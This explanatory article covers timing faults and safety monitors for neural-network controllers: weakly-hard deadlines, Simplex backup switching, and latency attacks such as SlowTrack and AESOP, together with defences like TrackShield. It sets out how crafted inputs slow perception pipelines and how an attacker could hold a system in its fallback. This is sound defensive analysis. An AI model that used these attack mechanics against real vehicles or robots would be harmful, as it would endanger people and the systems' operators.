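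Restarting the network can clear a hung library or corrupted memory, but a restart that takes 400 ms leaves the system without network output for 20 cycles. If a camera image caused the hang and the scene has not changed, the restarted network may hang again.

Stopping the machine is often right for an industrial arm with brakes, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause an accident.

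Switching to a backup controller keeps the plant under control only if the backup can still recover it. A backup that takes over when a car is already sliding may be unable to help. The backup can also fail for the same reason as the network, for example if both depend on a camera that has frozen. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such correlated faults and to design faults, both common in learned components. Using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces this risk.

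A system can combine these responses. It might hold the last command for one cycle, then switch to the backup, and stop the machine if the network has not recovered within a minute.

The designers also have to decide what to do with the late computation. The program can kill it and start again with the next reading, or let it finish and skip the next reading, which is called skip-next. If the network in the 20 ms loop would finish at 27 ms, killing it at 20 ms wastes the work already done, while skip-next produces a command from an old reading.

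Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, compared these choices on a benchmark of 133 industrial plants with conventional controllers. The choice between holding the last actuator command and sending zero affected control performance significantly more than the choice between killing the late computation and letting it finish.

### How many missed cycles a plant survives

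Unlike the robot arm's swing, the tilt of a pole balanced on end grows by itself. Suppose that it grows by a factor of 1.2 in every 20 ms cycle without a command, which is about how fast a weight on a light 12 cm rod falls. If x is the tilt at the start of a cycle and u is the amount by which the motor reduces it, then

next tilt = 1.2x − u

The motor can reduce the tilt only if its strongest push, u_max, exceeds the 0.2x that gravity adds. The pole is therefore recoverable only if

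x < u_max / 0.2

We measure the tilt as a fraction of this limit, so the limit is 1 and u_max is 0.2. This example leaves out the pole's speed.

If the network stops responding when the tilt is 0.4, and the actuators receive zero, the tilt over the next six cycles is 0.48, 0.58, 0.69, 0.83, 0.995 and 1.19. The pole survives five missed cycles but not six. After 120 ms, the motor isn't strong enough for even a perfect backup controller to recover the pole.

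The number of misses the pole survives depends on its starting tilt. It survives eight from a tilt of 0.2, but only one from 0.8. A 400 ms restart would multiply the tilt by 38, so the pole would survive only if its tilt were below 2.6% of the limit when the restart began.

Holding the last command can be worse than sending zero. Suppose someone knocks the pole to the other side just before the network hangs, so that holding the last full-strength push increases the tilt. The tilt then grows from 0.4 to 0.68 in the first cycle and to 1.02 in the second.

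### At most m misses in any k cycles

A rule that allows up to five misses in a row would not keep the pole up. After five misses the tilt is 0.995, and the strongest push reduces it only to 0.994 in the next cycle, because the push barely exceeds what gravity adds. The tilt takes 27 good cycles to fall below 0.4 again, and one more miss in any of the first 20 of those cycles would take it past the limit.

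A useful guarantee therefore has to cover the recovery as well as the misses. Engineers usually state this guarantee as at most m misses in any k consecutive cycles, and call a system with such a limit weakly hard. According to *SAW* (2020), which describes a tool for checking the safety of such systems, this limit allows firm guarantees that an ordinary soft deadline, with no limit on misses, does not.

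For the pole, the worst pattern under such a limit is a burst of m misses at the start of every window of k cycles. If the tilt starts at 0.4 or less, a missed cycle means zero command, and the controller pushes as hard as necessary in every other cycle, the limits are:

| Misses allowed (m) | Tilt after m misses in a row | Good cycles until the tilt is below 0.4 | Shortest safe window (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
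| 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 27 | 32 |

The pole can tolerate a miss in every other cycle indefinitely. It can also tolerate five misses in any 32 cycles, but not five in any 31. The average miss rate is a poor indicator of safety because the pole is far more sensitive to bursts than to scattered misses.

Bursts occur in practice. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio cite a survey in which practitioners reported interruptions lasting more than ten consecutive periods, with causes such as resets after hardware faults and lost network connections. Ten missed cycles would take the pole from 0.4 to about 2.5.

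*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) covers plants with several state variables. It describes each type of cycle by a matrix that turns the state at the start of the cycle into the state at its end. It then bounds the joint spectral radius, the largest growth factor per cycle that any permitted sequence of hits and misses can produce in the long run. If the upper bound is below 1, the loop is stable under every permitted sequence.

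They applied the method to a typical process-industry plant with a conventional controller and a period of half a second. "Open" in the table means that they could not settle the question with their bounds.

| Limit on misses | Kill, send zero | Kill, hold | Skip-next, send zero | Skip-next, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in any 2 | Open | Open | Stable | Stable |
| 1 in any 3 | Stable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
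| 2 in any 5 | Open | Open | Stable | Open |
| 2 in any 6 | Open | Stable | Stable | Stable |

This comparison favors skip-next. A cycle counts as a miss only if no computation finishes in it, so when a command arrives one cycle late, the second cycle counts as a success. Unlike the pole, the plant also settles by itself when it receives no command.

A proof that a loop is stable under one limit on misses also holds for stricter limits. For example, a loop that is stable with at most one miss in any three cycles is also stable with at most one in any four, because the looser limit permits every sequence that the stricter one does. Engineers can therefore analyse the controller once and check separately whether the computer's schedule satisfies the limit.

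*Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) offers a simpler sufficient test, a weighted average of the exponents for cycles with and without a controller run. Suppose that at small tilts, where the motor's limit doesn't matter, a good cycle multiplies the tilt by 0.8 and a missed one multiplies it by 1.2. If half the cycles are misses, the average factor is √(1.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.98 per cycle, so the tilt shrinks in the long run. The average doesn't show how large the tilt gets before then, and even a stable loop can cross a safety limit.

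### Why these results stop short of neural controllers

*Control-System Stability* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of matrix analysis for limits on consecutive misses and applied it to an industrial case. All these calculations assume a linear controller, which doubles its correction when the error doubles. A neural controller's response can change from one state to the next, so no single matrix describes a good cycle.

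There appears to be no published proof that a loop with a neural controller tolerates m misses in any k cycles. The nearest result is probably in *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (2020), which covers nonlinear loops where some transmissions fail. A neural controller makes a loop nonlinear, but an engineer would still have to show that the particular network and plant satisfy the theorem's conditions.

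Another starting point is the monitor that Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*. It bounds the network's command over a range of states and uses those bounds to calculate an interval for the plant's state one cycle ahead, allowing for disturbances and measurement noise. They tested it in a simulation of adaptive cruise control. The method relies on the network delivering a command in every cycle. To cover missed commands, a designer could replace the network's range of commands with zero or the held command and repeat the prediction for every permitted miss. Nobody seems to have tested this. The method also solves an optimisation problem to bound the network's command, so the monitor would need its own time limit.

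### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture lets designers avoid proving anything about the network if they can prove enough about a backup controller. Engineers originally developed it to test new controllers safely on critical systems. An untrusted controller, here the neural network, normally controls the plant, and a trusted backup can take over. A monitor decides which controller's commands reach the actuators. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the monitor examines both the plant's state and the command that the untrusted controller proposes.

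The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can bring the plant back to normal without breaking a safety limit on the way. For the pole, this region contains all tilts below 1 in either direction. With several state variables, engineers often look for a number

V(x) = xᵀPx

where x is now the list of deviations from the desired state and P is a matrix of weights. V is zero at the desired state and grows with distance from it. If the engineers can prove that V falls in every cycle under the backup's control whenever it is between 0 and 1, the state can never cross the boundary V = 1 from inside. It must instead move towards the desired state. The region V < 1 is an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and usually covers only part of the true recoverable region. If it also contains no unsafe state, the backup can take over safely anywhere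 inside it.

The monitor has to start the backup before the state reaches the boundary of the safe region. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) therefore uses two nested regions. The backup has to start after the state leaves the main controller's region but before it leaves the larger safe region.

The pole example shows how far apart the two boundaries must be. If the current tilt is x, the worst possible command pushes at full strength in the wrong direction and makes the tilt 1.2x + 0.2 after one cycle. This stays below 1 only if x is below 0.67. If switching takes another full cycle, the tilt must stay below 1 after two such commands, so x must be below 0.39.

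A monitor that checks the proposed command before it reaches the actuators can be less strict. At a tilt of 0.8, a push of 0.1 in the right direction leads to a tilt of 0.86, from which the backup can still recover, so the monitor can let the command through. When the network is late, the monitor has no command to check and must predict the effect of whatever the actuators will do instead.

The threshold for returning control to the network needs to be lower than the one for switching to the backup. If the monitor switches to the backup at a tilt of 0.67 and back at 0.66, a slightly poor command or a noisy measurement can make the controllers alternate every few cycles. With a return threshold of 0.3, the backup needs five cycles of full push to bring the tilt down from 0.67 before the network regains control.

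After a timeout, the monitor should return control to the network only when the state is below the return threshold and the network has produced a series of fresh commands that arrived on time. The threshold alone isn't enough because the network may hang while the pole is almost upright. The state would then already be below the threshold, and the monitor would immediately give control back to a network that isn't responding. The system also needs a limit on the number of attempts, in case the network keeps failing after each return.

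### A pendulum with a 24-microsecond margin

Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system for their inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides one computer chip into two virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux on one machine, with three virtual processors. The backup and the monitor run under a small real-time operating system on the other, with one virtual processor. Only this second machine can access the pendulum's hardware, so the Linux side can't send a command to the motor directly.

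The network has 4 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 1 output, with 769 parameters in total. The researchers trained it in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of networks and keeps the best. The backup multiplies each deviation from upright balance by a fixed number and adds the results.

Every 4 ms, a control task reads the sensors, sends the state to Linux, runs the backup, collects the network's command and sends one of the two commands to the motor. The backup's command is therefore always ready. The monitor runs every 2 ms at higher priority and checks for a fresh command and a recoverable state. The second check uses the V calculation, and the researchers call its result an instability index.

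When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the backup. It returns control when the index falls below 0.1, a value the researchers chose by experiment. Because V contains squares, an index of 0.1 corresponds to about 32% of the distance from balance to the boundary.

In a test on the real pendulum, someone gave it a strong push. The network drove the pendulum towards instability, the monitor switched to the backup, and the backup restored the balance before the network resumed. The researchers also measured how long each step took over 10,000 samples, in microseconds:

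| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.789 | 2.387 |
| Reading the network's command | 1.694 | 3.179 |
| Calculating the instability index | 0.174 | 0.382 |
| Deciding which controller to use | 0.113 | 3.124 |
| Sending the state to Linux | 1.697 | 3.693 |
| End to end, including the network and communication | 288.579 | 3,975.657 |

The longest end-to-end time is about 14 times the shortest and leaves only 24 microseconds (0.6%) of the 4,000-microsecond period. A later run could be slower than the longest one observed, so the design depends on the check for fresh commands. The experiments that Nesti and colleagues describe don't deliberately delay the network, so they show how the system responds to a push but not to a timeout.

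The researchers acknowledge that the stability guarantee also has a gap. Their monitor tests the current state, but it would have to predict the state one step ahead to guarantee stability, because a bad command could move the pendulum from inside the region to a state from which the backup can't recover. They left the prediction out because computing time was short, their region is a cautious estimate, and the problem never occurred in their extensive experiments.

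They checked the estimate by simulating starts from many points on the region's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup did not fail from any of these points, though they note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. The omission is probably harmless on this pendulum, where one step lasts only 4 ms. On a slower loop or with a stronger motor, a single command could move the state much further.

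### When one step of prediction is too short

Even a monitor that predicts one step ahead may switch too late if its model is wrong. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, using a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 m of the path it follows, with a control period of 50 ms. They calculated recoverable regions in advance for different path curvatures, and the monitor combines the regions that apply to the path ahead. It can choose between a slower backup with a larger region and a faster backup with a smaller one.

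In simulations with the same equations that they had used for the regions, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. One step of prediction was enough in all 4,000 runs, and the robot strayed at most 0.98 m from the path. They then moved to a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally to the real robot, again with deliberate faults:

| Prediction | Largest deviation, realistic simulation of a circular path | Largest deviation, real robot on circular paths |
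|---|---|---|
| 1 step (50 ms) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (250 ms) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (500 ms) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (750 ms) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The real robot broke the 1 m limit with every combination of backups when the monitor predicted only one step ahead. Ten steps were enough with either backup alone, but not always when the monitor could switch between the two. Only 15 steps kept the robot within the limit in every test. The proof behind the regions assumes a robot without wheel slip or slow motors. The researchers found the necessary prediction length by trial and suggest including these effects in the proof instead. A longer prediction also makes the monitor intervene earlier, which gives the main controller less freedom.

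In the last test, they let a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steer the robot along an urban track, with the prediction set to 12 steps. Apart from switches at the start and end of the track, the backups intervened three times in three runs, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. Three runs are few, but they show that the monitor can leave a reasonably good network in control most of the time.

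On this robot, Jäger and colleagues tried return thresholds of 80%, 90% and 100% of the boundary value of the region that the backup had to reach, and found no systematic difference. This contrasts with the pendulum's 10%, so designers should probably test the threshold on each plant. The monitor's own computing time averaged 0.028 ms over 81,749 cycles, but reached 4.13 ms in the slowest case. That is acceptable in a 50 ms period but would take up about a fifth of the 20 ms loop.

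### A rover with safety zones and a simulated attack

Calculating a recoverable region requires a model of the danger, and there may be no practical model for a vehicle among unexpected obstacles. Nesti and colleagues used distances instead in their second experiment, in which a small rover drives along a corridor. A laser scanner measures the surroundings ten times a second, and the program reduces up to 300,000 points to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons uses these distances to calculate a speed and a turning rate.

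The rover enters three zones as it gets closer to an obstacle. The backup caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next, and stops the rover in the innermost. A human operator then has to confirm the stop before the network can drive again. The backup and monitor use only the laser scanner. The camera is connected to the network's side of the computer and is used to recognise a printed code at the end of the course.

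The researchers set the zone sizes by experiment, because the rover slides on the smooth floor when it brakes. To check the zones, they drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones slowed it in stages. They made the side zones smaller than this speed would require, because the corridor is only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. Protection at the sides therefore depends partly on the network's normal limit of 1 m/s.

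On the 20 m course, the rover normally reached the end without a safety stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the backup triggered a stop within one 100 ms scanning period. At 1 m/s, the rover travels up to 10 cm in that time before it starts to brake.

The rover had much more timing slack than the pendulum. More than 99% of 10,000 test messages made the round trip between the two virtual machines in 10 microseconds or less. In 3,000 runs, the whole exchange with the network consistently met the 100 ms deadline. However, both virtual machines ran Linux, so the safe side lacked the small real-time operating system it had on the pendulum.

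To simulate a cyber-attack, the researchers added an input on the network's side that multiplies its commands by a chosen factor. An outside user set the factor to 2, so the network could command up to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more and came closer to the walls, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The zones limited the rover's speed in the bends and on part of the straight, and it reached the end without a safety stop.

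Nesti and colleagues concede that this "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The attacker used an input that the researchers had provided, and did not try to break out of the virtual machine, overload the shared memory or delay the network. The test does show that the backup can limit excessive speed commands without identifying their cause. An attacker could also do harm without sending a dangerous command, by repeatedly forcing the system into its fallback. Anyone who can trigger this rover's innermost zone can stop the rover until an operator intervenes.

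## Inputs that make the computation slow, and limits on work

An attacker can force a system into its fallback by making the network respond late. In a latency attack, the input is chosen to make the network take unusually long or use an unusual amount of energy. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Shumailov and colleagues, who slowed Microsoft Azure's translation service by a factor of 6,000.

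The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts latency attacks with ordinary denial of service, in which an attacker floods a server with requests. A latency attack can work with a single request of normal size, so limits on the number or size of requests do not stop it. Most latency attacks increase the number of items that one stage of the program passes to the next, such as candidate objects in an image or tokens in a text.

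Some image classifiers save time by ignoring unimportant parts of a picture. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made such classifiers process every part, which raised the number of operations by 44–100% without changing the class they assigned. A monitor that checks only the output would therefore not detect the attack.

### Which networks an attacker can slow down

The spacecraft controller performs the same number of multiplications for every input. Networks like this, with a fixed sequence of operations, are therefore largely unaffected by inputs designed to slow the computation. Cache misses and other programs can still delay them, but the input has little influence on either.

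Hardware that skips multiplications by zero is an exception, but the effect on image classifiers seems to be small. According to the survey, a later study measured at most about 3% more energy use and could not reproduce the original results.

A network that does a fixed amount of computation can also feed a stage whose amount of computation varies. Some newer object detectors always produce the same number of candidates and need no separate step to remove duplicates. When researchers attacked these detectors in the TrackFlood study, the detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but the program that tracked the detected objects slowed down.

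Measurements on ordinary data do not bound the computation time under attack. The sample bound for timeouts requires the next input to come from the same source as the past ones, but an attacker chooses an input because it is unlike them. Ten thousand images of normal traffic may each contain at most 40 objects, even if the detector can report more. The slowest attack input found so far does not bound the time either, since someone may find a slower one. Designers need a bound derived from the program, or a limit that the program enforces.

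### When a slow stage breaks the deadline

Suppose the whole computation normally takes time T, and one stage accounts for a share f of it. (T stood for the timeout in earlier formulas.) If an attack makes this stage A times slower and changes nothing else, the new total is

(1 − f)T + A·f·T = T(1 + f(A − 1))

Let D be the time by which the network has to finish. The total exceeds D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

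In the running example, T is 8 ms and D, the latest safe timeout, is 16 ms. If an object-processing stage takes a quarter of the time, f is 0.25 and A must exceed 5. The stage normally takes 2 ms and the rest takes 6 ms, so the stage can grow to 10 ms before the total passes 16 ms. A stage with a 5% share would have to become more than 21 times slower, and one with a 50% share more than three times slower.

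This explains why a large slowdown in one stage can slow the whole pipeline much less. SlowTrack, an attack on camera systems for self-driving cars, slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 454 on average, but the whole pipeline by a factor of 28. If the formula holds for these averages, tracking normally took about 6% of the pipeline's time.

The formula can also show that a stage needs no further protection. Every detector has a maximum number of candidates it can produce, and if the stage stays below the threshold at that maximum, no input can make it miss the deadline. An independent evaluation cited in the survey concluded that removing duplicate detections on a graphics processor could not use up a budget of 100 to 500 ms. It also found that attacks on this step did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the detector, so an attacker would have to know exactly which one a system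 uses. The timing result is reassuring for systems with budgets that large, but it does not cover the 20 ms loop, which has only 8 ms to spare.

The share f can be misleading if the input determines which stages run. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches for the route through a chain of networks that requires the most computation. In one test, a wildlife camera's detector passed only animals it labelled as elephants to a second, computationally heavy classifier. The detector reported 0.06 elephants per image on ordinary images and about 1,277 under attack, and the processing time rose from 21 ms to 8.8 seconds. Attacks aimed at the detector alone raised the processing time to at most 0.21 seconds. The networks had untrained weights, so the test measures computation, not accuracy.

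The attack multiplied the elephant classifier's workload by more than 20,000, although on ordinary images the classifier's share of the time would be tiny and the threshold for A would look safely high. For a stage that seldom runs, designers should ignore its share and add its longest possible time to the time of everything else.

### Ending the wait or limiting the work

When a timeout expires, the system stops waiting and goes without the answer. A work budget limits the number of items that a stage processes, so the stage finishes in time but may leave out something real.

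Suppose the detector in the 20 ms loop takes 6 ms, and the next stage takes at most 0.1 ms per object. Twenty objects take 2 ms, so the usual total is 8 ms. An attack that adds 130 spurious objects raises the total to 21 ms. With a timeout alone, the program stops waiting at 16 ms, discards the work on all 150 objects and switches to the backup controller. With a budget of 90 objects, it produces a result by 15 ms, but the 60 objects it left out may include some of the 20 real ones.

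The right limit on the number of objects depends on how the stage's running time grows with that number. If the stage compares every object with every other, its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. Twenty objects might still take 2 ms, but the stage would reach its 10 ms limit at about 44 objects, instead of the 100 that linear growth would allow.

A budget limits only the work it counts. Choosing which 90 objects to keep also takes time, and if the program sorts all the candidates first, an attacker can make the sorting slow. The loop still needs its timeout because a budget doesn't prevent delays from a hung library or a competing program.

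The time budgets for separate stages must together fit within the deadline. If the detector takes 6 ms and each of the two stages after it may take 8 ms, the total can reach 22 ms. An attacker who makes both stages use their full budgets in the same run breaks the deadline without exceeding either limit.

### Limits at the entrance and limits at the exit

A limit bounds a stage's work only if the program applies it before the work begins. Many detectors propose thousands of overlapping boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates. A common software package lets users limit how many boxes leave this step. In the independent evaluation, lowering that limit from 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes a detector produced under attack from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the normal number. But the program applied the limit after comparing all the candidates, so it did not remove duplicates any faster.

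Limiting the number of candidates that enter the step does bound its work. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, passes at most 25,000 candidates to the step, and the later YOLOv8 at most 8,000. In the evaluation, attacks on YOLOv5 could make this step take 2 seconds on an ordinary processor, while YOLOv8's lower limit kept it under half a second. Both times are far too long for the 20 ms loop, so the loop's designers would need a much lower limit.

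A limit on how many items one stage outputs also limits the work of the next stage, unless that stage stores items. A tracker, for example, links detections in successive images so that each object keeps its identity. It stores a track for each object, keeps it for a few images after the object disappears in case it returns, and compares the stored tracks with the new detections. With two pedestrians in view, it makes about 2 × 2 = 4 comparisons per image. If the detector may report at most five boxes per image and the tracker stores each for four images, an attacker who supplies five new spurious boxes in every image can build up 20 tracks. The tracker then makes 20 × 5 = 100 comparisons per image, even though the detector never exceeds its limit.

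### A budget inside the tracker

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that puts the limits inside the tracker. The tracker compares tracks with detections in three rounds per image. Before each round, TrackShield limits the number of tracks and the number of detections. The researchers set each limit so that 99% of clean images from the same video would stay within it, with a small margin. For their main video, this allows at most 564 comparisons per image, whatever the attacker does.

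TrackShield also monitors quantities such as the number of stored tracks and the share of detections that match an existing track. If these look unusual, it limits how many new tracks the tracker may start. If they look unusual in three of the last five images, it also deletes tracks that seem spurious.

The researchers tested the defence on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded Nvidia computer, with images from the SlowTrack attack. They created the images with full knowledge of the unprotected pipeline and no limit on how strongly they altered them, so they were testing against a powerful attacker. Since the pipeline takes about 40 ms on clean images, they counted an image as late if processing took more than 50 ms.

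| Condition | Average tracks stored | Average tracking time | Images later than 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor's responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attack, fixed limits only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The fixed limits alone removed more than 90% of the tracking time, yet most images were still late. Tracking can take about 13 ms without making an image late if the other stages take their usual time. But the averages imply that the attack also slowed those stages by 2 to 3 ms, which the threshold formula leaves out. The limit of 564 comparisons holds throughout, but it does not bound the tracking time, because most tracks that exceed the limits stay in memory and the tracker still has to update and sort them. Their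 number grew steadily during the test, so a longer attack would presumably have made tracking even slower.

Deleting tracks kept the tracker on time, but while the deletion is active, it removes every new track, including those of real objects. A pedestrian who steps into the road during the attack would therefore probably never appear in the tracker's output. In a separate accuracy test under attack, the tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real object positions without the defence and 12,047 with it.

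A controller that reads the tracker's output must not treat an empty list as proof that the road is empty. The tracker could report how many items it left out, and the monitor could start the backup controller if the tracker leaves items out for several images in a row. A single omission would be a poor trigger, because the limits also caused omissions in about 11% of clean images.

On clean video, the defence reduced the main accuracy score only from 57.6 to 56.5 and added about 1 ms to tracking time. But on one crowded video, the attack had little effect, raising the average number of tracks from 41.5 to 50.2. The full defence cut that average to 4, so it probably did more damage there than the attack alone would have done.

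Gu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to TrackShield. Such an attacker cannot push the comparisons past their limit, but could try to slow a stage that has no limit. One experiment used a different tracker that has such a stage, in which it calculates a description of each detected object's appearance before the limits apply. Under attack, the defence reduced this tracker's time from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per image, and calculating the descriptions took about 10.85 seconds of the remaining time.

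### What the limits throw away

A simpler defence limits the number of detections that enter the tracker. TrackFlood tested one, with an extra limit for each region of the image so that spurious objects could not fill the whole picture. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, this brought the total processing time to within 1–3% of normal. For one detector, though, the limit that achieved this admitted only 42% of the detections in clean images. At the same attack strength, TrackFlood found no missed 33 ms deadlines with one common tracker even without the defence. It would not be worth discarding more than half of the real detections to prevent a slowdown that causes no missed deadlines.

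The attack in *AESOP* shows how much a system can slow down when a limit takes no account of which items are real. Li and colleagues used fully trained networks to build a traffic-monitoring system in which a detector sends images of cars to a module that reads licence plates. Under attack, calls to this module rose from 6 to 9,315, and the system's speed fell from 0.578 images per second to 0.006, or about one image every three minutes.

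Raising the confidence threshold for detections from 0.25 to 0.5 removed 40% of the extra calls but increased the speed only to 0.009 images per second. The attack produces high-confidence detections, so a confidence threshold is a weak filter. This is also a concern for TrackShield, which keeps the detections with the highest confidence when it can't keep them all. Processing detections in groups of 16 increased the speed to 0.018 images per second.

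A limited-size buffer between the modules restored the speed, but only by dropping 96.7% of the detections. If it drops real and spurious detections alike, it also loses about 29 of every 30 real cars. Li and colleagues point out that the loss is silent. A monitor that checked only whether results arrived on time would report a healthy system.

A safer buffer would count what it drops and pass the count on. It could also choose what to keep according to the controller's task. For braking, the nearest objects matter more than those detected with the highest confidence, so the buffer might rank objects by distances measured with a laser scanner, which an altered camera image cannot change. None of the defences here used such a ranking, so its value under attack is unknown.

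### Token limits

For controllers that generate their commands token by token, entry and exit limits are the same, because a limit on the number of output tokens also limits the work of producing them. With the earlier figures of 4 ms for reading the input and 0.5 ms per token, the model can generate 24 tokens by 16 ms. The 0.5 ms figure has to hold for the last token too, since later tokens may take longer as the stored results grow. The time to read the input depends on its length, so the input needs its own limit.

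Many models already have a token limit, but a limit meant to stop endless output does not ensure that a controller meets its deadline. The survey cites a study in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens. In the 20 ms loop, 500 tokens would take 254 ms, or more than 12 cycles.

The program has to enforce the limit by stopping the generation. Asking a model to be brief usually shortens its output but does not guarantee a limit, and someone who controls the input may be able to override the request. Training can also shorten the output. One method reduced a model's written reasoning on mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225 in ordinary use, but it did not set a maximum.

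Stopping the generation can leave a command incomplete. If a movement takes eight tokens, one for each of eight motors, and the model spends 20 of its 24 tokens on reasoning, the limit cuts the command off after the fourth motor. The program must reject the fragment, because moving four motors without the others could be worse than moving none. It could instead allow at most 16 tokens of reasoning and reserve the last eight for the command. The command would then always be complete, but the designers would have to test how good it is when the model stops reasoning early.

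### Forcing the system into its fallback

In SlowTrack's simulator tests, cars under its attack crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. A car that stops safely when its perception is late might avoid most of these crashes. But the attacker could then stop the car at will, and repeated timeouts would keep it out of service as effectively as a crash.

An attacker can keep the backup in control permanently by slowing only some of the inputs. Suppose the monitor returns control to the network only after 50 commands in a row have arrived on time, which takes one second. The attacker then needs just one slow input per second, or 2% of the inputs. If the monitor required only ten on-time commands, the attacker would need five slow inputs per second, but a network with a real fault would also regain control sooner.

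Restarting the network after each timeout makes the attack even easier, because one slow input then delays the loop by the whole restart time. The program should therefore record the number of items along with each timeout, and restart the network only if that number was normal. A limit on the number of returns to the network has a similar weakness. If the machine shuts down after the fifth failed attempt, an attacker needs to cause only five failures to shut it down.

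Limits that hold off an attacker can also turn away legitimate users. The survey describes a service in which small devices send difficult images to a shared server, and attackers flood the server by making easy images look difficult. Limiting all requests from unidentified devices cut the 99th-percentile response time for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 ms. However, the server then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified devices, up from 2.8%. The devices had to use their own smaller networks for the rejected requests, and overall accuracy for legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

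A work budget makes timeouts rarer, which gives an attacker fewer chances to trigger the backup. But the monitor should probably also start the backup when the budget keeps excluding objects, and an attacker can cause that instead. The backup must therefore be able to run for as long as an attack lasts, and the attacker's input must not be able to slow it. The rover's backup is fairly hard to slow, because the size of a laser scan is limited however many obstacles there are. However, it cannot keep running for as long as an attack lasts, because its last resort is a stop that only an operator can lift.
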